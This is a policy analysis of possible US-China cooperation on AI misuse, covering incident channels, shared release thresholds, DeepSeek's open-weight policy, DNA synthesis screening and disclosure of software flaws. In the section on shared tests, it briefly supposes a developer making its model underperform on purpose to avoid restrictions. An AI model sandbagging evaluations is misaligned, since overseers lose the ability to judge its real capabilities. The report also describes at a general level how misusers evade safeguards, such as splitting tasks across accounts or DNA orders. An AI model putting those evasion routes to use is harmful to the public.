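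Some Americans fear that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Karson and Koh reply that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both expect to benefit about equally. They see signs that Chinese concern is growing, such as a 2025 national emergency plan that lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Their reply is persuasive about setting up the channel, which requires little of either government. It is less persuasive about keeping the channel open, since Beijing withheld contact in 2022 to make a political point even though both sides gained from having a line.

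### Sharing information about people who misuse models

Chan also proposes that the two countries share information about people who have tried to misuse AI models, both during emergencies and at other times. This would include what these people did, examples of their prompts and the model's outputs, patterns of behaviour, their likely aims and who they might be. For instance, if Anthropic banned a criminal group and the group then opened an account with a Chinese company, that company might recognise it. Sharing this information would make safety arbitrage between hosted models harder, but it would not affect anyone who runs a private copy of a model.

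The items on the list carry different risks. A general description, such as a warning that attackers now split a forbidden task among several accounts, would help any developer and reveal little. Detailed patterns would help more, but they would also reveal what a company monitors for. Prompts and outputs might contain working attack code or hazardous biological information. Email addresses and payment details would be the most useful for finding a particular person and the most dangerous if that person were innocent. Chan made a similar point to EconoTimes or other reporters in November, suggesting that the two sides start with technical information that gives away no sensitive details.

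Anyone in Beijing can already read much of this threat information in published reports from Anthropic, Google and the FBI. Publishing is simple and needs no agreement, but criminals read the reports too, and companies leave out account details and methods that still work. An exchange between governments would be worth the effort mainly for that omitted material, which is also the hardest to share safely.

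If Anthropic had sent Beijing its evidence on the GTG-1002 spying campaign before closing the accounts, it would have revealed how it caught the operators to the government it suspected of backing them. An intelligence service on either side could also copy criminals' methods from these reports. Companies could reduce these risks by sharing only after they had closed the accounts, and only when they saw no sign of state involvement, though that is often hard to rule out.

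A suspicious account is also weak evidence of a crime. Some of the scientists in Anthropic's five biological cases may have been doing legitimate research, and a company that gave their names to foreign police could put their careers or freedom at risk. The law also limits such transfers. Chinese companies need official approval before giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement, and American rules in force since April 2025 restrict bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China.

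The two governments also disagree about what counts as misuse. Chan's list of dangers includes deepfakes and malicious rumours, and China prosecutes people for spreading rumours online. If an exchange covered everything on that list, Beijing could ask for the account details of its critics abroad. There is a precedent at Interpol, the international police organisation. Its constitution bars it from political cases, but it circulated a Chinese request for the arrest of Dolkun Isa, an exiled Uyghur activist, and withdrew the notice only in 2018. Chinese officials might in turn fear that Washington would use any names they shared for sanctions or indictments.

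Limiting the exchange to biological weapons and attacks on essential services would remove most of these cases, especially if the act had to be a crime in both countries. Leaving out names would protect people further but would make it harder to catch anyone. That seems a reasonable tradeoff at the start, because a description of a method can improve safeguards without identifying a suspect.

Companies could share some information directly, which would be faster. American developers can already do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several of them founded in 2023. Bringing in Chinese developers would be difficult while American companies accuse some of them of covert distillation. The signs that reveal a criminal, such as clusters of false accounts, can also reveal a company copying a model, so an American developer that explained how it detects misuse might help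 a suspected copier avoid detection. Each side would also have to assume that the other's intelligence services could obtain whatever it shared.

National computer emergency response teams already exchange technical notices across borders. They could act as intermediaries, removing customers' details and passing on only what a defender needs to recognise an attack. In September 2026 OpenAI called for broader, secure channels through which governments and operators of critical infrastructure worldwide would share information about threats and newly found weaknesses, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). These channels would include the hospitals and banks that often see an attack first, though a small hospital would also need staff who could act on a warning.

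## Common rules for testing and releasing models

Chan's first proposal in the Brookings exchange would apply before something goes wrong, whereas an incident channel is useful only afterward. He wants the United States and China to agree on guidelines for releasing AI models, including limits on what models may produce on cyber, chemical and biological subjects. In a fuller version, developers in both countries would test each new model for dangerous abilities and decide who gets access by comparing the results with an agreed threshold.

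The main purpose of common rules is to prevent safety arbitrage, in which malicious users switch to less strict models. In July 2026, University of Cambridge researchers reported that militants of the Nigerian group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, in some cases to design explosive devices, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). This doesn't show how much the models helped. But people who already use products from five companies in two countries could easily stop using any that became stricter.

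### One model, from test to decision

Suppose a developer in either country has just finished a model called M. The thresholds and results in this example are invented. A model crosses the biology threshold if it at least doubles the share of novices who succeed at a harmless stand-in task, and the cybersecurity threshold if it takes over an undefended practice network in at least half of its attempts.

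Testers start with a version of M that has no safeguards, because anyone who downloaded the weights could remove the safeguards. Of 100 novices with only web search, 10 complete the biology task, compared with 14 of another 100 who also use M. That is 1.4 times as many, which is below the threshold. But M takes over the practice network in 6 of 10 attempts, so the developer can't publish the weights.

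The testers then turn the safeguards on and try to get around them. The two countries have agreed that a public service may give useful help with an attack in at most 1 in 100 attempts, and M does so in 2 of 400. The developer can therefore offer M to the public as a hosted model. Some security firms need the hacking ability that the filters block, so the developer gives them a less restricted version after checking who they are and which networks they are allowed to test.

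Other results would have led to other decisions.

| What the testers find | Who gets access |
|---|---|
| M is below both thresholds even without safeguards | Everyone, including by download |
| M is above a threshold, but its safeguards hold | The public, through a hosted service only |
| The safeguards fail too often for public use, but some users have a good reason to need M | Vetted users only |
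| Vetting and security are too weak for the harm M could do | Nobody outside the developer |

### What exists in China

China's broadest statement on these dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework. A national standards committee, TC260, published the first version in 2024 and the second in 2025, and released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Version 2.0 warned that extremists or terrorists could use AI to learn how to make biological and chemical weapons. The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that cyberattacks have become far more automated and larger in scale, which is changing the contest between attackers and defenders.

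The framework is not binding, and China's Foreign Ministry says it sets out recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that version 3.0 recommends that developers check safety during training but gives independent evaluators no legal right to observe it.

China's binding rules apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Some services need a security assessment and must register with the regulator before launch, and officials can inspect the training data and algorithms. But Zhao points out that publishing a model's weights may not count as providing a service to the public, so the law is weakest where the developer cannot monitor users.

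On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy that addresses this gap for its own models. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that the company will assess open weights separately from its hosted service and test them without the service's protections. In each area of risk, the company compares the new model with existing models.

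- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish the weights after its usual safety assessment.
- **L2:** The model matches or beats the best open-weight model but is weaker than the best hosted ones. DeepSeek must check it against "red lines", and an internal ethics committee must approve publication of the weights.
- **L3:** The model matches or beats the best hosted models. DeepSeek may publish the weights only if its assessment shows a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines.

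Inc. Russia reports that if an L3 model fails, DeepSeek can delay the release, substitute another version or limit particular abilities, and may still offer the model as a hosted service. This is close to the rule that M's developer followed. But DeepSeek wrote the policy, appoints the committee and can change both. It has not yet withheld any model under the policy. If it did, customers who wanted open weights could turn to Alibaba or Moonshot. A rule that covered all three companies would keep DeepSeek from losing customers to the other two for being cautious.

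Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also released advanced models with reduced hacking ability. It cites the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only about 31 of 857 models (3.6%) from nine leading Chinese companies. Many of the others may have been too weak to need such tests, and companies may have tested some without publishing the results, but foreign governments have little evidence for judging their safety.

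### What exists in the United States

Under the executive order of June 2026, the US government asks developers to let it examine their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies need not say whether they took part and that the criteria are confidential. This secrecy prevents Beijing from matching the US standard. German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* calls the review only "nominally" voluntary. A company that wants good relations with the White House may indeed find it hard to refuse. CAISI, the government's testing centre, works on both biological and cyber risks, but it has no power to stop a release.

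American developers set their own thresholds, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels and Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework with such thresholds and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law covers expert-level help with biological weapons, but its provision on cyberattacks is aimed at models that act without meaningful human oversight, so it might not cover a criminal who closely directs a model. The law applies to both open-weight and hosted models, but it lets developers choose the thresholds and doesn't forbid any release. New York has a similar law due to take effect in January 2027.

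On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. An auditor could find that a company had broken its own rules, but this would help little if the rules were too weak.

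| Measure | Biology and cyber | Is it binding? | Does it reach open-weight release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: governance framework | Warns of both | No | Only as advice |
| China: rules on public services | Mainly unlawful content | Yes | Probably not |
| China: DeepSeek's policy | Both | No | Yes |
| US: government review and CAISI | CAISI tests both; the review's criteria are secret | No | Cannot stop it |
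| US: developers' frameworks | Both | The largest developers must follow theirs under California law | Depends on the company |
| US: White House accord | No known thresholds for either | No | No known rule |
| US: California law | Both, but cyber only in part | Yes | Yes, but cannot stop it |

None of these measures gives a government clear power to stop a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. A common minimum standard would therefore require governments to do more than officially recognize each other's rules.

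### How much the two countries already agree

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents collected in April 2024, including government policies and company papers. They rated the overlap on dangerous capabilities as moderate, though it was stronger on chemical and biological weapons. Both sides wanted tests before release and protection against the theft of model weights. They recommend that the two governments discuss which capabilities to test for and how to keep advanced models from non-state actors.

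Chinese and American tests had different purposes. A Chinese state-linked institute placed hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same group as gambling and pornography. The American documents focused on uplift, meaning how much a model would add to a user's ability to cause harm. A model might pass the Chinese test by refusing to name a poison but fail the American one by helping a novice work out why an experiment had gone wrong. If the two governments agreed only to "test for biological risk", each could keep its own test and claim to have met the standard.

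The comparison is also out of date. Its American side relied heavily on an executive order by Joe Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025, ending the federal duty to report on the most powerful models. On the Chinese side, Siddiqui and colleagues found that a 2024 revision of a safety standard mentioned AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. Beijing has since given these dangers more attention in its guidance, while Washington has moved from a reporting duty to voluntary review. The two governments now agree more about the dangers than about whether to compel companies to address them.

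### Where to put the threshold

Computing power is the simplest thing to measure. Biden's order required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers know this number before they run any test, and reporting it reveals little about what a model can do. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, and distillation can transfer ability to a much smaller model. Computing power is therefore better for deciding which models to test than which to release.

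DeepSeek's comparison with existing models has a different weakness, because the threshold for review rises as more capable models are released. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best hosted model scores 80. A new DeepSeek model that scores 65 is L2, so the committee must approve it. Once that model is public, one that scores 64 is L1 and does not need approval, although it is as dangerous as it would have been before. If the best hosted models improve at the same pace, open-weight models could pass any fixed level of danger without ever reaching L3. The red lines are supposed to prevent this, but they apply only from L2 upwards and rest mainly on expert judgement, according to Actualno.

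A fixed threshold would not move in this way, but it can be very hard to measure a model against it. In M's biology trial, the best estimate was a 1.4-fold increase in success, but with 100 people in each group, the 95% interval ran from about 0.65 to 3, so M might have made no difference or tripled the novices' chances. If developers had to show that the whole interval was below 2, they would need about 460 people in each group, even with the same estimate of 1.4. Such a trial would have six times as many participants as the largest real one.

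In practice, governments would have to rely on quicker tests and decide what to do when the results were unclear. Since nobody can recall published weights, it makes sense to let the public use models with unclear results through a monitored service, but to require stronger evidence of safety before anyone can download them.

### When a rival's model is already as capable

A developer may argue that withholding a model achieves nothing because a rival has already released an equally capable one. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The copy stayed below OpenAI's "High" capability level. OpenAI also compared it with other open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and concluded that it added little to the biological ability already available. DeepSeek's L1 rule follows similar reasoning,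 so American and Chinese developers can each point to the other country's releases to justify their own.

The argument is fairly good when the rival's model is open-weight and has the same dangerous abilities, although a second model might still add some risk, for instance by running on cheaper machines or being easier to retrain. It is bad when the rival's model is hosted, because publishing a model as capable as Claude would let people run privately what they could previously use only under Anthropic's supervision. DeepSeek's policy reflects this difference by applying its strictest test to models that match the best hosted ones.

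An exception for models that rivals already match could also undermine the common rule, because one careless release would free every other developer from the limit. The two governments could reduce this problem by applying the exception to each ability separately, so that a rival's open hacking model would not excuse the release of a model that helps with biological weapons. They could also require the developer, before release, to give the other government its evidence that a rival's model already has the same ability.

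### Checking users and protecting weights

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet users before giving them access to advanced abilities, The Irish Times reports. Legitimate requests are hardest to tell from dangerous ones in biology. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity, says that the information used to create a biological weapon is also used to create an antidote or a vaccine. Because the questions can be identical, a filter can't separate them by wording alone, and the developer has to know who is asking.

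Vetting mostly inconveniences honest people. Suppose 1 applicant in 1,000 intends harm, and a check catches 90% of those applicants but rejects 5% of honest scientists. Out of 10,000 applicants, the check would stop nine of the ten dangerous ones and turn away about 500 honest ones. That many wrongful rejections might be acceptable for access to the most dangerous abilities if rejected scientists could appeal, but would be excessive for ordinary biology.

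Vetting is even harder across borders. If a virologist in Wuhan applies to an American company for access to its model, the company may be able to confirm her job but not what her laboratory will do with the answers. Her government could vouch for her, but the American government might not believe it. Recognised universities could instead vouch for named projects, with access limited to each project's subject. A university that lied would lose its recognised status. The developer would also have to keep records of use, which would reveal details of unpublished research to a foreign company. It would be simpler for each country's developers to serve only their own country's scientists, but this would leave out researchers in countries with no leading developer.

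Limits on access also fail if somebody steals the weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could develop common standards for protecting them, such as requirements for secure hardware and ways for an outsider to confirm that protections exist without seeing the weights. Countries already share encryption standards while keeping their own secure systems private. But each government may fear theft by the other most. Neither would want to describe its defences in detail, and an intelligence service might prefer the other side's models to stay easy to steal. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore look for common ground in the threat from skilled hackers who work for neither state.

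### What the two sides could exchange

Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of technical work and judge that rivals could cooperate more easily on protocols and verification methods than on shared infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols reveal little and give the rival little help because they mostly write down what both sides already know. They are easier to agree on when they specify a result, such as "outsiders cannot obtain help with a weapon", and let each developer decide how to achieve it. But governments also use standards to favour their own companies, so even a protocol could cause a commercial dispute.

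Evaluations are riskier because a good test has to get the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", a testing technique that also made models better at many tasks. A technique that brought out a model's full hacking ability could be just as useful to a spy agency. A precise score for a dangerous ability also helps someone trying to build a model with that ability, because they can use it to measure their progress.

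The risk therefore depends on how much detail the two sides share.

| What they share | Benefit | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and thresholds | Both know which models need restrictions | Low, though each may push for a line that suits its companies |
| General methods, such as how to recruit novices or when to remove safeguards | Results become comparable | Low |
| General-purpose software for running tests | Each side can repeat the other's work | Low to moderate, since someone could hide a flaw in it |
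| Results for a particular model | Warning of a dangerous release | Moderate, because they reveal ability |
| Test questions and answers | Both can run the same test | High in biology and hacking |
| Techniques for getting the most out of a model | More reliable tests | High |

The plans so far fall mainly in the safer rows. Bessent expects an exchange of testing practices, and Qi proposes limited technical exchanges between regulators and research institutions. Neither needs to include test questions or results. Regulators could, for example, work through M's case together and see whether they reached the same decision. If they didn't, they would learn where their rules differed without revealing anything about a real model.

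### Would shared tests help attackers or reveal secrets?

Common tests could teach people how to do harm. Questions that separate a competent weapon-maker from an incompetent one also show what a weapon-maker needs to know, especially if they come with answers. The more governments and companies that hold a copy, the more likely it is to leak. A leak would also spoil the test, because the questions could end up in training data and raise a model's score without changing what it can do for a user.

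Much of this risk disappears if the two countries agree on the method and each writes its own questions. They might agree that a biology test must cover practical problem-solving, use unpublished questions and include a comparison with experts. Each side would then have to trust that the other's questions were hard enough, which they could check with harmless questions of similar difficulty. Bucknall and colleagues also point to early experiments with secure environments in which one party can test another's model while keeping the questions private.

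Test scores can reveal a country's capabilities even if the questions stay private. If a Chinese model did very well on an American hacking test, Washington would learn something about what Beijing's hackers might be able to do. A developer that expected this could make its model perform badly on purpose, which would also help it avoid restrictions. Reporting only whether a model had crossed the threshold would reveal less, but it would make a false result harder to notice.

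The objection is weakest for open-weight models. Anyone can download and test them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek and Kimi without China's cooperation. American and Chinese testers could start by separately evaluating the same few open-weight models, some from each country, and comparing which ones they found had crossed a threshold. Neither side would have to open a private model to the other, and any disagreement would come from differences in how they tested.

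## Controls on DNA orders, software flaws and criminal groups

Some proposals put controls on the steps an attacker must still take, such as buying genetic material, getting into a network or collecting a ransom, rather than on the AI model. A company can check a DNA order without knowing whether the customer got the idea from Claude, DeepSeek or a textbook, so an attacker gains nothing at this step by switching to a laxer model. But attackers can look for a laxer supplier, or for a country whose police won't pursue them.

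### How companies check DNA orders

Biologists often send the DNA sequence they want to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it to them. *DNA synthesis screening* means checking these orders, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the company usually compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer looks suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order.

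Suppose a company receives two orders for the same fragment of a dangerous virus, and its software flags both. The first comes from a vaccine laboratory at a well-known university, whose biosafety officer confirms the project, so the company ships it. The second comes from a man who gives a home address and no employer, and the company refuses it. The software cannot distinguish between the orders because the sequences are identical, but without it, staff would have to question everyone who ordered a harmless gene.

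Firms with about 80% of the world's synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily, according to ChinaTalk. The rest still matter because a malicious buyer needs only one careless supplier. About 34% of the world's providers are in China, but *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, by the Tianjin University biologist Weiwen Zhang (2025), put sales in the Chinese market at 0.9 billion yuan out of a global 7.16 billion in 2023, or about 13%. These figures suggest that many Chinese providers are small, and small companies can least afford screening staff. Two of the largest Chinese providers, BGI and GenScript, belong to an international consortium whose members promise to screen.

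Even if every company screened its orders, a buyer refused by one could try another. If each company missed 5% of dangerous orders and their mistakes were independent, a buyer who tried ten companies would have a 40% chance that at least one would ship. If the other nine learned of the first refusal and all turned the buyer away, the chance would be 5%. The real difference is probably smaller, since companies with similar software would tend to miss the same orders, but sharing refusals would still help.

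A buyer could also split a dangerous sequence into pieces that look harmless separately. Researchers led by Ben-Gurion University in Israel have built a tool that examines all the pieces in an order together and estimates how hard it would be to join them into a known toxin sequence. On their own test data, it detected every disguised sequence without a false alarm, according to Tin Tức's *Israel phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*. But the tool can only examine the pieces it is given, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warns that a buyer could spread them over several suppliers, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. To detect this, suppliers would have to compare orders, which would mean telling a competitor or a government what their customers are working on.

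Some laboratories make their own DNA with machines called benchtop synthesisers, so they don't have to order it from a supplier. ChinaTalk considers these machines a limited danger for now because of their cost and the limited length of DNA they can make. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says scientists can also alter existing DNA instead of building it from scratch, so even perfect screening would leave other routes open.

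### When AI redesigns a dangerous protein

Screening software checks DNA orders for sequences that resemble known dangers, so a protein that behaved like a toxin but had a different sequence might pass. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could produce such proteins. They used open-source design software to create more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and tested four commercial screening systems on them, according to heise online's *Study: Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*. The systems could not detect the variants reliably.

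The team and the developers then repaired the software, which greatly improved detection of the variants most likely to keep the original protein's function. Press reports at the time put the average detection rate for these variants at about 97% after the repair. The study took place entirely on computers, and Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the researchers did not show that any design would be dangerous. Someone hoping to exploit the remaining 3% would have to find a design that passed the check and worked in a laboratory.

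The result is reassuring about companies that install such repairs, but the others remain a concern. Developers will also have to make new repairs as design tools improve. The Hindustan Times article argues that somebody must pay for this work and check that companies install the repairs, because a system that passes a test today may fail one in a year.

### The rules in each country

The American government published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. The Biden administration issued a stronger version, OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), under its executive order on AI and tied it to federal research money. Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, which left the future of screening uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026).

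The replacement was issued on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Washington, explains how it works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen all but the shortest orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, confirm who its customers are, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will test suppliers rather than rely on their assurances. A benchtop machine must not run any job that verified software has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

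王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the work in time. The rule also leaves out the many machines that laboratories already own. Manufacturers may offer to buy these back, but they don't have to.

The rule's largest gap is that it doesn't cover private buyers. The lone amateur whom a chat model might help has no federal grant to lose, so the rule reaches that person only if suppliers decide to screen everyone. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for that. In January 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and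 DNA manufacturers in asking Congress for mandatory screening, in an open letter presented in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The manufacturers' support is harder to dismiss than the AI companies', because suppliers and their customers would bear the expense, while AI companies would pay almost nothing. Firms that screen now have to compete with firms that save money by not screening.

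China had no mandatory national screening of DNA orders when ChinaTalk reviewed its rules shortly before the September 2026 talks, although a few sections of its Biosecurity Law could plausibly support it. Chinese scientists have been arguing for more screening. *Mechanisms and Applications of Gene Synthesis Screening* (Wang, Sun and Zhang, 2025) presents it as a way to supplement, and partly replace, rules that rely on fixed lists of dangerous organisms, because new genes and microbes increasingly don't fit the lists. The paper describes a single platform that would connect regulators, suppliers, equipment makers and users, and monitor risky orders as they come in. The platform could catch orders split among several companies, which the American design may miss, but it would also show officials a great deal of private research.

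According to ChinaTalk, China could find customer checks easier than the United States does because the state already verifies most people's identities. This would establish who a customer is, but not what they intend to do. A Chinese rule would also need several ministries to work together, and the Asia Centre for Health Security's *Emerging Biosecurity Landscape in China* (2026) lists coherence among ministries as something China still has to improve.

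### What a joint standard would add

American and Chinese experts have already written biosecurity guidelines together. In 2017 Tianjin University led scientists from more than 20 countries in drafting guidelines for scientists' codes of conduct, China Daily reports. The university completed them in 2021 with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies. The *Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines* contain ten voluntary principles on topics such as training, research management and care in publishing results. They set no standard for checking DNA orders, but the two universities finished them while their governments were quarrelling over the origin of COVID-19.

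Wormuth, a former US Army secretary who leads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, wants biosecurity high on the agenda of the US-Chinese AI talks. Zheng's reply to Chan is compatible with this, since he would keep non-state actors from getting risky AI capabilities and "enabling inputs", of which DNA is an obvious example.

Each government can require its own DNA suppliers to screen orders without the other's agreement, and would be safer for doing so even if the other did nothing. ChinaTalk cites an estimate for Britain that every £1 spent on screening prevents £3.50 in losses. It therefore recommends "demonstrated" cooperation, in which each country takes steps it wants to take anyway and shows the other the evidence. This avoids the worst problem in the two-state example, where one side could lose by holding back alone.

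A joint standard would mainly help with buyers who order from abroad. If both countries tested suppliers in the same way, a buyer refused by a company in Boston could not simply order from a careless one in Shenzhen. The two governments could also make sure every supplier received software fixes, and share warnings about refused orders. Honest scientists would need some protection, perhaps by leaving out of the warnings any customer who later satisfied a supplier that their order was legitimate.

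Such a scheme creates a conflict between openness and secrecy. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the 2030 goals of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants to prevent attackers from working out which suppliers might let an order through. But American scientists will need a public list of certified suppliers, which also reveals who is not on it. The two governments could privately exchange the names of suppliers that failed a test, but each would then know the weak points in the other's industry.

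Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that if suppliers must screen orders to sell in the United States, foreign companies may start screening to keep their American customers. This would require little diplomacy, but Chinese suppliers have no commercial reason to meet an American standard if they expect to lose the American market anyway. Washington was due to publish a list of "biotechnology companies of concern" by 18 December 2026, and in October the Treasury proposed banning certain investments in Chinese biotechnology, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026).

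Beijing might find screening of DNA orders more acceptable if it were based on the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2026) argues that screening fits the treaty because it controls access to prohibited material without hampering peaceful uses, and recommends that members recognise this explicitly. China could then present screening as a duty it accepted when it joined the treaty in 1984, rather than as a concession to Washington.

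### Who learns about software flaws first

Companies that screen DNA orders had fixes ready before Wittmann and colleagues published. Computer security researchers call this *coordinated disclosure*. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, the maker prepares a patch, and they publish the details once the patch is ready or an agreed deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days, so that makers can't ignore the problem indefinitely. The practice protects users only if nobody who learns of the flaw early uses it to attack them, and the US and Chinese governments each doubt that the other can be trusted with that knowledge.

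Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery. The same rules forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A government has a legitimate reason to want early warning, but a patch often takes longer than two days, so officials may learn of a flaw while every user is still exposed. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, concluded in 2023 that the reports also reach China's Ministry of State Security, which carries out hacking operations. Microsoft had already linked the rule to greater use of unknown flaws by Chinese state hackers. The timing is consistent with that link but doesn't prove that the hackers got the flaws from the reports.

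The Log4j case shows how the rule affects researchers. Log4j is free software that records what a program does, and developers around the world had built it into their products. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in it and told the volunteers who maintain it, as coordinated disclosure requires. In December the ministry suspended its security partnership with the company for six months because Alibaba had not promptly reported the flaw to the government.

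The United States does not require companies to report every flaw to the government in this way. Its agencies look for flaws and buy them, and an interagency group decides whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. The White House published the rules for this *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* in 2017. The NSA said in 2015 that it disclosed more than 90% of the flaws it found, but that figure doesn't show how serious the undisclosed flaws were.

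One of the others was a very serious flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA used it for years, until someone obtained the agency's attack tool and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017. A month later, attackers whom Washington identified as North Korean used the flaw to spread the WannaCry ransomware to more than 200,000 computers. The attack disrupted hospitals across England and locked machines at Chinese universities and petrol stations. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it. Chinese officials can reasonably cite this case when Americans complain about the 48-hour rule.

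AI makes a short period of advance knowledge more valuable. It can help turn a flaw into working attack code within hours, as it did with the Java flaw, so 48 hours is now plenty of time to prepare an attack. If an American company's model finds a flaw in a Chinese router and the company tells the manufacturer, the Chinese government will know two days later. If the company stays silent, everyone who owns the router, including Americans, remains exposed to anybody else who finds the flaw.

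### Protecting hospitals and shared software

Before the September talks, American officials raised the idea of AI laboratories in both countries "police[ing] themselves" and sharing information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. The officials also worried about a future Chinese model with Mythos's hacking ability. Cooperation between laboratories would help against people who misuse hosted models, but fixing the software flaws that criminals exploit would help against attacks using any model.

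Open-source software is a good place to start, because the United States and China run much of the same code and anyone can see whether its maintainers have fixed it. The two governments could agree on a short list of widely used programs, help pay the people who maintain them, and promise that reports of flaws in these programs would go straight to the maintainers. Washington would have to stop withholding these flaws for its spies to use. Beijing would have to exempt the listed programs from its rule on reporting flaws, or promise that the reports would not reach its intelligence services.

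Both promises would be hard to check, and each would take away some spying tools, so the list would have to be short. But the arrangement could do some good even if both sides cheated. Whenever a maintainer fixes a flaw that the NSA or the Ministry of State Security has been keeping secret, the flaw loses much of its value to the agency and to any criminal who has stolen a copy of the exploit.

Hospitals are harder to protect jointly. In 2015 American and Chinese experts at the UN agreed that no state should knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure in peacetime, and in 2021 a larger group of governments confirmed that this includes health care. Neither agreement is binding, and both apply only to states, so they don't cover ransom gangs. The United States has also accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in American power and water systems to prepare for a conflict, which China denies.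 The two governments are unlikely to let each other inspect their hospital networks, but they could share information about the flaws that gangs are exploiting in hospital software, and each could warn its own hospitals. Stopping the gangs would also require arrests, and governments have a mixed record of keeping promises to make them.

### The 2015 accord on commercial spying

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also promised to answer each other's requests for help with cybercrime, and set up regular ministerial talks and a hotline for such requests. The accord did not cover ordinary spying, so hackers could steal aircraft designs for the air force without breaking it, but not for a state-owned manufacturer.

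FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that the number of networks China-based groups broke into had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord, so the accord can't explain all of it.

The decline has several other possible explanations. The United States had charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in May 2014 and was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit, so the threat of punishment may have mattered more than the promise. Xi was also reorganising the army and curbing officers who hacked for private profit, for his own reasons. Or the best hackers may have moved to more careful groups that FireEye could not see, in which case the true decline was smaller than it appeared. More than one of these explanations could be true, and a count of detected break-ins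 cannot distinguish between them.

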